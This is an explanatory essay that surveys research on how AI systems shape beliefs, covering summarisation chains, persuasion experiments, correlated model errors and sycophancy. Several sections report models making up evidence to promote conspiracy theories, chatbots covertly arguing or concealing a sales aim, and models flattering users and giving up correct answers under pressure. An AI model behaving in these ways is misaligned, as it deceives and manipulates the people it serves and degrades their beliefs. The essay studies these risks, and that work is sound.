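AI systems increasingly summarise text that other AI systems have already summarised. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, February 2026) tested how this affects information by passing texts through chains of 100 steps, with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash at each step. Each copy of the model saw only the previous version and was told to share its important parts with the next AI system. The researchers ran 100 chains for each text, then had the model rewrite each chain's final version for a human reader.

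In one text, a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, the researchers tracked 26 facts, quotations and qualifications. On average only 8.8 survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, but the vote count survived in only 30%. Qualifications disappeared fastest, with half gone after one step. For example, a councillor's warning that the budget was "likely to increase" could vanish or turn into a flat statement. The final versions were about 50 words long, and rewriting them for people restored almost nothing.

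In other texts, retelling removed differences in assertiveness and viewpoint. Ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners ranged from very tentative to extremely assertive, scoring between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale. After 100 steps they all scored about 4.4. An article that presented three views of data privacy kept fewer than one of them on average. When a text contained several arguments, the ones that people find persuasive survived better than weaker ones, but neither side of the debate had a consistent advantage.

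Human chains tend to amplify threats, whereas the AI chains made most emotional texts milder. A post expressing anxiety about a new job was still mainly anxious after 100 steps in 96% of chains, but in only 27% when the model rewrote it for a human reader. Most of the anxious posts then became hopeful. The human chains about triclosan also grew less alike as they went on, so comparing several would have exposed some of the errors. Comparing chains that use the same AI model would reveal much less, because they tend to lose the same things.

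Ghafouri and Ferrara then showed the original or final versions to about 200 people for each type of text.

| What readers did or thought | Original | After the AI chain |
|---|---|---|
| Answered factual questions about the library story correctly | 81% | 42% |
| Found the tentative sweetener text credible (1–7) | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Found the assertive sweetener text credible (1–7) | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Would share the tentative sweetener text (1–7) | 3.2 | 4.2 |
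| Thought a text about a controversial speaker was fair to both sides (1–7) | 6.5 | 4.5 |

Readers noticed some of the damage, rating the shortened library story as less informative and the text about the speaker as much less fair. Their support for the library plan and for hosting the speaker hardly changed. Only the sweetener texts gained credibility, and their original wording was unusually timid or boastful, so readers may have had good reason to prefer more moderate versions.

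The experiment tested one model with a single instruction to give only the important parts, so a different instruction might preserve more. Few real texts pass through 100 AI systems, but qualifications began to disappear at the first step. Readers found the tentative text more credible after it had lost much of its cautious wording, although the evidence behind it had not changed.

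## How far one conversation with an AI moves one person

When people retell a claim, they tend to leave out the reasons for it and the doubts about it. Someone talking to a chatbot can ask for the reasons, object to them and get an answer to each objection.

In most experiments on conversations with an AI, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a persuader, and rate it again. A control group discusses something unrelated, and the difference between the two groups shows the persuader's effect. This effect is an average, so an effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that a quarter of the people moved 40 points and the rest didn't move.

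### AI systems against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive AI systems and increasingly skilled people were. Its four preregistered experiments comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three experiments concerned ten British policy proposals. The AI systems were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a program. A typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes.

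The human persuaders were skilled and had a financial incentive to try hard. Some were the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Others were professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research. The best persuader in each group won £1,000.

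| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI systems' lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each debater and online worker separately, and none matched the AI average.

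Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw which of their conversations had worked and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance.

In the fourth experiment, the humans had a task they knew well, raising money for charity. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After each conversation, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

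A pound is a small sum to give away, and changing people's opinions doesn't guarantee changing their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that a persuader's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. All their persuaders were also strangers communicating by text, and a family doctor might be more persuasive than a stranger who has won debating competitions.

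### Candidates and campaign advertisements

Voters' views of candidates seem harder to move than their views of policies. Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots talk to voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American trials, a conversation of about six minutes shifted support by nearly four points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

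That is still a lot by the standards of political campaigns. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which campaign advertisements moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The two measures aren't the same, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI models with advertisements directly. In experiments with 19,145 people, seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

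An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, did less well. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) had 5,198 people either talk with it about immigration or watch a video of a human advocate, and found no distinguishable difference in how persuasive the two were.

### Why the AI systems win

Elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also tested the AI systems at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Under those limits, the AI systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

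The slower AI systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 at full speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, the AI systems were not significantly more persuasive than people. With the slower systems, participants also gave much lower ratings for the strength of the arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings of the AI's warmth fell only about half as much.

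So the main cause seems to be the quantity of information, but it's less clear why quantity persuades people. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also wrongly treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. The AI systems could have produced a similar number of claims for the opposite side, so the number itself is almost no evidence. Participants would have to judge the content of the claims, and they have little time to examine 37 of them in 14 minutes.

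Slowing the AI systems down also gave participants more time to think of objections, and participants found the slower version more human. Seeming more human could have made it less persuasive, because people may resist an argument less when they think it comes from a machine. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports experiments in which people were more receptive to the opposing side's message, and more willing to share its arguments, if they believed an AI had written it. Many of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could presumably guess that they were talking to an AI when 294 words appeared at once, but this is unlikely to explain much of the AI systems' lead. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which an AI reduced belief in conspiracies whether or not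 people thought they were talking to an AI.

### What makes one AI more persuasive than another

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier experiments that also suggested information helps make AI persuasive. In them, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with a range of models. The table shows how much various changes added to a model's persuasive effect.

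| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (freely downloadable models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

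The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in their further training, but this made a bigger difference to their persuasiveness than the 3.2 points the researchers estimate a hundredfold increase in computation would add. People without a large budget can afford to have a model pick among draft replies. This raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, making the small model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

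The small benefit from personal information is surprising, given how much people worry about messages tailored to each voter. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Dialogues on Democracy*, in which an AI discussed claims of fraud in the 2020 election with Republicans who believed them. The conversations reduced the participants' confidence in the claims, but adapting the arguments to each person's values worked no better than adapting them to the facts in dispute.

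It is less clear how much conversation itself adds to persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from one. Argyle (2025) found that tailored messages and interactive conversations were not much more persuasive than a single generic message.

Psychological techniques persuaded people less than information did. Telling a model to appeal to people's moral values, or to use a canvassing method that draws out their own experiences, was less effective than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion.

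One result seems to conflict with this. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several ways of weakening an AI's arguments against conspiracy theories. Forbidding the AI to use evidence or reasoned counterargument clearly weakened them. Making it write half as much had no clear effect, although it then made about a third fewer claims. But that reduction may have been too small for an effect to show. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI systems, the number of claims fell by two thirds and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, as they assume in their analysis, making a third fewer claims would reduce the effect by only about 1.5 points. The comparisons in *Just the Facts* had margins of error of around four points, so they could easily have missed a change that small.

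### More claims, more of them false

Models that gave more information also tended to be less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was instructed to argue with facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The false claims seem to have been a by-product of this strategy, not the reason it worked. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion also did not increase with the number of false claims once they allowed for the total number of claims.

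Participants could barely tell how accurate their partner was. In the 2026 contests, their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of claims that were inaccurate. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people felt they had learned just as much from them.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

If listeners can't tell true claims from false ones, an AI should be able to promote falsehoods about as well as it corrects them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

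The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. Participants' belief in the theory averaged about 55 out of 100 at the start. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it, though the difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o of the time produced similar results, and it promoted the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to.

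Arguing for the truth did produce large changes of belief more often. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while promotion moved only 7% that far. But people who heard the case for the theory thought the AI's arguments were stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more.

In a third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Promotion then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11. Promotion's effect shrank partly because the AI ended up arguing against the theory in some conversations. Even when it kept promoting the theory, it raised belief by about a third less than the unrestricted model did.

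The remaining effect came largely from true statements used misleadingly. Fact-checking rated only 6% of the AI's claims for the theories as clearly false, but the AI could still select suspicious facts and leave out their context. Someone who checked each claim would miss the problem, as with the Metro Bank rumour, where the share price really was falling.

The fourth experiment compared four newer models with their normal safeguards. The researchers told each model that it could invent evidence.

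| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it tried | Claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 4% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so people came to believe the theory less. Evidently, a developer can make a capable model hard to use for this purpose, at least for someone who only asks. Claude made far fewer false claims than Gemini but raised belief more, which again suggests that these models don't depend on false claims to persuade people.

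In a second conversation after the first experiment, the AI told the people who had heard the case for the theory that it had misled them, and rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Conditions for the correction were close to ideal, since it came immediately, reached everyone and dealt with the exact claims each person had heard. Outside an experiment, people may never learn that they were misled.

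### Believing a claim and passing it on

In the fourth experiment, participants also drafted a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory by 24 percentage points and raised the proportion who would share one opposing it by 22 points.

Promotion had much less effect on the posts. Claude and Grok each raised the proportion of people willing to share a supporting post by just under 9 percentage points, and Gemini raised it by 4, but none of these increases was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 reduced the proportion, because it mostly argued against what it was told to promote. Across all the conversations, debunking affected posts 28 times as much as promotion, but GPT-5.2's refusals inflate that figure. Where the models followed their instructions,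 debunking had about three times as much effect.

Promotion and debunking had moved people's private beliefs by nearly the same amount, so unequal changes in belief don't explain the difference. It appeared even among people whose beliefs hadn't moved in the AI's direction. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. A person might decide that a theory probably has some truth to it but not want to endorse it publicly.

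If someone whom an AI has misled keeps quiet, the error stops with her, while someone who has heard a good rebuttal may pass it on. But the posts were only drafts, and people can also spread a claim in private. Being wrong about a conspiracy theory is also unusually embarrassing, whereas the nurse who told her neighbour that boiling was enough had no reason to hesitate, because her advice sounded like common sense. And the participants were ordinary people who were unsure of a theory, but a few enthusiasts share most of the fake news on Twitter.

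### How long the effects last

Some of the effect of a conversation lasts for weeks. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their 2025 study a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found effects that lasted up to 21 days. In those conversations, an AI could make people less confident in their political views but not more confident.

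The 2026 contests had a longer follow-up. In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect immediately (points) | Effect 5–10 months later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| People | 7.3 | 0.4 |

The human canvassers' remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had an effect on donations.

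Most of the fading seems to happen early. About 14% of the AI systems' effect remained after five to ten months, whereas only about 1% would have remained after five months if people had kept 40% of it each month. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different models. The effect of debunking may last longer. In a 2024 study, conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the magazine Reason reports that the effect persisted for at least two months. This may be because someone who has learned a specific fact that contradicts a theory can recall it whenever the subject comes up.

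People's partial return to their earlier views fits the Friedkin–Johnsen model, but these follow-ups don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations would build up.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use instead of in a survey. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

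| Treatment | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Equivalent shift on a yes-or-no question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

One open conversation therefore moved people about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert argument. The most likely reason is that people encountered little of the covert argument. The chatbot had to wait for users to raise the policy, and most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot often. Few Americans asked a chatbot even about the 2026 midterms.

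An AI also persuades less when it hides its aim. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested a shopping chatbot that promoted certain products. People chose one of these products about 61% of the time when the chatbot could sell freely, but only 41% of the time when it was told to conceal its aim. When a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning disclosed the promotion, the figure was 55.5%, and the drop from 61% could have been due to chance. *Just the Facts* likewise found no detectable loss of persuasion when participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds.

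A chatbot that hides its aim to persuade has to keep its answers close to ordinary informative ones, because sending 37 claims in favour of a tax to someone who asked for help with a budget would reveal that aim. Ordinary informative answers may hardly persuade at all. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, models moved people's views when researchers told them to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect when they simply discussed the issue.

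Timing may have widened the gap. If the researchers measured attitudes soon after the open conversation, its effect was still fresh, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old and their effect had probably begun to fade. Participants in the open conversation may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. That is unlikely to explain most of the difference, since people in the 2026 contests still showed some effect many months later.

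Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. One campaign's experience supports this conclusion. It used chatbots to text voters during the 2026 midterms, and only 1.7% of those it contacted replied (Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Participants in experiments, by contrast, have already agreed to give a persuader their attention.

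The field experiment covered only one economic policy and one chatbot, and its users already had a view for the chatbot to argue against. Someone who asks whether boiling removes lead may have no view and may act on the first answer. A chatbot could also steer conversations towards its subject instead of waiting for users to raise it, or leave out facts on many subjects at once. The average of 0.034 may include many people who hardly mentioned the policy, so we can infer little from it about how far covert argument moved those who discussed the policy often.

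## Many people consulting the same few AI systems

A chatbot can give many people the same mistaken belief without trying to persuade anyone. Suppose the residents estimate the lead concentration in their tap water, with independent errors that average zero. Each then asks the same chatbot, which is about as accurate as a typical resident, and moves their estimate part of the way towards its answer. The table shows the expected squared errors, taking a typical resident's as 100.

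| Weight on the chatbot's answer | Average resident's squared error | Squared error of a very large crowd's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 68 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

At a weight of 0.2, each resident's error becomes 0.2 times the chatbot's error plus 0.8 times their own. Individual estimates become more accurate on average, so nobody has a personal reason to stop asking the chatbot. But although the residents' own errors still cancel out across the crowd, the chatbot's error doesn't. The crowd's average therefore becomes only as accurate as that of 25 independent residents, however many people join.

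The crowd can also benefit if its members already share an error that the chatbot doesn't make. For example, if residents who remember last summer's bacteria all assume that boiling removes lead, they would do better to ask a chatbot that correctly answers that it doesn't.

AI systems can spread a shared error through a whole society only if they make systematic errors, different systems make the same errors, and people absorb those errors. If different systems made different errors, people who use different chatbots would still be wrong in different ways. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested all three conditions using questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events.

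### Three models and 568 forecasts

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose answers became known between 2019 and 2025. All three models overestimated it, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation between two models' errors (r) averaged 0.77 across the three pairs. By the formula for the effective number of judges, three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

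Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022 to test whether people had absorbed the models' errors. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what the models would say, but they also moved towards the truth, which explained the shift. After allowing for this, a 10-point gap between the models and the crowd was associated with a shift of only 0.2 points towards the models. The margin of error ran from −0.3 to 0.7, so a large effect on this website is unlikely. A small effect remains possible, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

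Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy the models, because the crowd's mean squared error was 0.084, about half that of the best model. People who are less accurate than a chatbot on a subject might be much more likely to copy it.

Spiro then compared the models' average errors on five subjects with those of forecasters before ChatGPT, and found a correlation of 0.87. Both overestimated "yes" most on technology, by 25 points. Spiro concludes that the models learned biases that people already had. On this view, an AI adds few new errors, but it may repeat a common one to people who mistake its answer for independent confirmation.

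The evidence for this is weak. The correlation after ChatGPT's launch was −0.28, but with only five subjects, some with fewer than ten questions, chance could easily produce a change that large. Chance could also have produced some of the earlier resemblance. The earlier period had only 16 technology questions, and a few unexpected outcomes among them would have pushed the models' and forecasters' errors in the same direction.

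### Shared mistakes or shared ignorance

Unexpected outcomes also make the figure of 0.77 harder to interpret. Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose two people forecast tosses of a fair coin and always give heads a 50% chance, which is the best possible forecast. Both have an error of −0.5 when the coin lands heads and +0.5 when it lands tails. Their errors correlate perfectly, although neither has made a mistake.

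In general, a forecaster's error has two parts:

error = (forecast − best possible forecast) + (best possible forecast − outcome)

The second part is the same for everyone. Suppose every event has a 30% chance of happening. The second part then has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If two forecasters miss the 30% by independent amounts, typically 10 points, the first part has a variance of only 0.01 for each of them. The correlation between their errors is then 0.21 ÷ 0.22, or about 0.95, even though they misjudged the probability independently.

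The crowd's accuracy gives a rough limit on how much of the correlation in Spiro's result could come from unpredictable outcomes. Unpredictability can account for at most the crowd's whole squared error of 0.084, and the variance of the models' errors was about 0.16, so unpredictability alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5 at most. The models must also share another source of error, but it could be missing information instead of bias. They received only each question and a background description, while the forecasters could follow the news.

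A direct way to separate shared mistakes from shared ignorance would be to give several people the same questions and information as the models, then calculate the correlation between their errors in the same way. If people's errors also correlated at 0.7, the models' figure would be unremarkable. Spiro cites a typical human range of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from a different study with different questions.

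### Newer measurements of agreement in error

The three models are also old. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 113 forecasting questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar forecasts, while Grok 4 differed more. This comparison doesn't use the outcomes, so chance in how the questions resolved can't make the models look more alike. But the forecasts may be similar because they are accurate, rather than because the models share errors.

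Questions with a known correct answer avoid both problems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice tests that hundreds of models had taken. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

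Models that have nothing in common could still give the same wrong answer, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowed for the difficulty of each question in the same data, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. They also found that this correction can hide real similarity, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If similar models all get a question wrong for the same reason, the correction treats the question as hard. OpenAI's models seemed independent of one another when analysed alone, but similar when analysed with other companies' models.

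Human answers can be used to measure difficulty independently of the models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each question, and their majority answer counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli then shuffled each model's errors among questions that people found about equally hard. This left a correlation of 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of the original correlation.

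Kohli estimates that panels of ten people on this and two similar tasks were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the answer most people gave was counted as correct. Still, when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. The three pairs of models with the most similar errors each came from two different companies, so asking a second company's chatbot is a weak check on the first.

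Adding more models hardly helps. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used similar tasks, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested models on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The figure for Chen's models in the table comes from applying the usual formula to their average correlations of 0.38 and 0.46.

| Study | Number of models | Effective number of judges |
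|---|---|---|
| Spiro | 3 | 1.2 |
| Kohli | 9 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Chen | 15 | 2.0–2.4 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 | 2.0–2.2 |

Average correlations between pairs of models can understate how often every model fails at once. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed the same 17 problems, about 2.5 times as many as the pairwise correlations would predict. Some of these may not be real failures, since a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

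In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on about 90%. At least one model was right on 98% of questions, but a user would not have known which one to believe.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models on ten sets of questions. Pairs of models shared wrong answers more often than chance, even after allowing for how strongly each question drew other models to the same wrong answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum possible, the excess averaged roughly 0.09 for the pairs whose writing was least alike and 0.17 for the most alike. Different models therefore share mistakes, but fewer than raw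 agreement rates suggest.

### How people take over an AI's views

People often accept an AI's wording of their own opinions. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave an AI a rating, notes or a full paragraph setting out their view on a political issue. The AI used this input to write a paragraph, which the researchers asked participants to edit until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed the paragraph only 23% of the time, and usually slightly. Many may have been satisfied with it, so this result alone doesn't show that the AI changed anyone's mind.

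A writing assistant can also influence which ideas people consider. Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) wrote with an assistant that favoured one side of an issue. They felt in control because they could reject its suggestions, but the suggestions still affected which ideas they used. In a larger experiment in 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those who used an assistant that favoured one answer wrote texts that leaned towards it, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards.

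People can keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. In a 2023 study by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, volunteers classified images in a simulated medical task with advice from an AI that made a systematic error. The volunteers made the same error, and many kept making it when they worked without the AI.

Imperfect advice can still be useful. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate even when its instructions made it overconfident.

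Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, use the term "belief offloading" for relying on an AI to form or maintain one's beliefs. It differs from saving a password on a computer, because a belief guides what someone does and how they reason about other things. They set out three conditions:

- **Uptake:** the person holds the belief at least partly because of what the AI told them.
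- **Formation:** they reason from the belief or act on it.
- **Integration:** the belief lasts and continues to guide them in other situations.

A resident who asks a chatbot about lead in her water, believes its answer that boiling is enough and boils a pan of water meets the first two conditions. If she still boils her water a year later and advises a friend with a new baby to do the same, she meets the third. Guingrich and colleagues point out that most users rely on ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so an update to one of these models could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often belief offloading happens.

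### A machine's discovery that outlasted the machine

What people learn from an AI can also spread to others who never used it. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) studied this with 1,155 people playing a puzzle. Players made ten moves through a network, winning or losing points on each link. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People rarely found it because they tend to avoid early losses, but a computer program learned it after practising on 1,000 networks.

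The researchers created 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of these populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. Players in later generations saw the scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing which were machines.

In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the best strategy. In 9 of the 15 populations that started with machines, at least one person in every later generation used it, although only the first of those generations could learn directly from a machine. Between 30% and 50% of people in these later generations could explain that they were accepting losses on purpose, so they weren't just copying moves.

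The strategy spread because it worked and everyone could see the scores. In the first generation that could learn from others, 90% of players chose to learn from a machine. A bad strategy would have scored poorly and probably died out. Many false beliefs aren't tested this way. Someone who believes that boiling removes lead from water can't see or taste that the lead is still there. The medical experiment shows that people can also retain an AI's error, but it didn't test whether they would pass it on.

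### Chatbots that agree with each user

One danger is that a chatbot gives everyone the same answer, but chatbots also tend to agree with whatever the user already thinks, which researchers call sycophancy. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured sycophancy in GPT-5.4-mini under different instructions. One test measured how often the model agreed with an opinion the user had stated. In another, the model answered factual questions and a simulated user repeatedly argued for a different answer.

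| Instructions | Agreed with the user's stated view | Correct under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 55% | 82% |
| No special instructions | 72% | 60% |
| Agree with and validate the user | 90% | 9% |

A flattering chatbot can make people surer of what they believe without giving them new evidence. Suppose a resident is 70% confident that boiling removes lead, and a chatbot agrees with her. If she treats this as an independent opinion as reliable as her own, her confidence rises to 84%. But if the chatbot confirms 90% of users' correct beliefs and 70% of their false ones, its agreement adds only ln(0.9/0.7), or 0.25, to her log-odds, and her confidence should rise only to 75%. The chatbot may also agree with her neighbour, who thinks boiling doesn't help. Both then become more confident, and each will find it harder to persuade the other.

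If the chatbot only strengthens the views people already have, it doesn't create a new shared error, and a majority vote among the residents would come out the same. But they become less likely to correct one another, and any error they already shared becomes harder to shift. For example, the residents who remember last summer's bacteria would each hear that boiling was a sensible idea.

Experiments suggest that flattery changes how confident people are more than which side they take. Naveed and Fain cite a study by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which conversations with a sycophantic AI made people more extreme and more certain in their political attitudes. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI became more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

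Naveed and Fain also had 200 people discuss three policy questions with versions of the chatbot that had been given different instructions. The instructions made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions, but with only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate effect. People who used the version that put accuracy first were more likely to lose confidence than those who used the ordinary one. They also found it less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy. A company that trains its chatbot to please users therefore has a reason to make it more agreeable, even if this makes it less accurate.

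### When people converge and when they move apart

Which tendency is stronger probably depends most on whether the user reveals an opinion. Someone who asks "Does boiling remove lead?" gives the chatbot no opinion to agree with, so she will probably get much the same answer as everyone else. If she writes "We've been boiling our water, so the children are safe, aren't they?", she gives it a view to confirm. AI summaries in search engines should mostly make people's beliefs converge, since search queries often state no opinion. Chatbots have more opportunity to flatter users in long conversations, or when they store users' earlier remarks.

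On technical questions, many people have no firm view and little ability to check the answer, so they are likely to adopt whatever the chatbot tells them. In politics and personal quarrels, people more often start with an opinion and argue when the chatbot disagrees. The ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini often gave in to that kind of pressure. A model's shared errors should therefore spread most easily among people who don't care much about a question, while flattery has the most effect on people who care about it.

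According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026), AI advice is also more likely to make people's decisions alike when a few companies dominate, their models give similar answers and people act on the advice without checking it. Personalised systems and more varied questions make this less likely. But personalisation only helps a crowd if it brings in different evidence. If it just repeats people's own opinions back to them, their errors stay different, but nobody learns anything.

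Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people either to state their opinion before asking a chatbot a question or to ask without stating one. If the account above is right, the views of people who gave no opinion would end up closer together, including on questions the chatbot gets wrong. The views of those who gave their opinion first would stay further apart, and they would become more confident in them.

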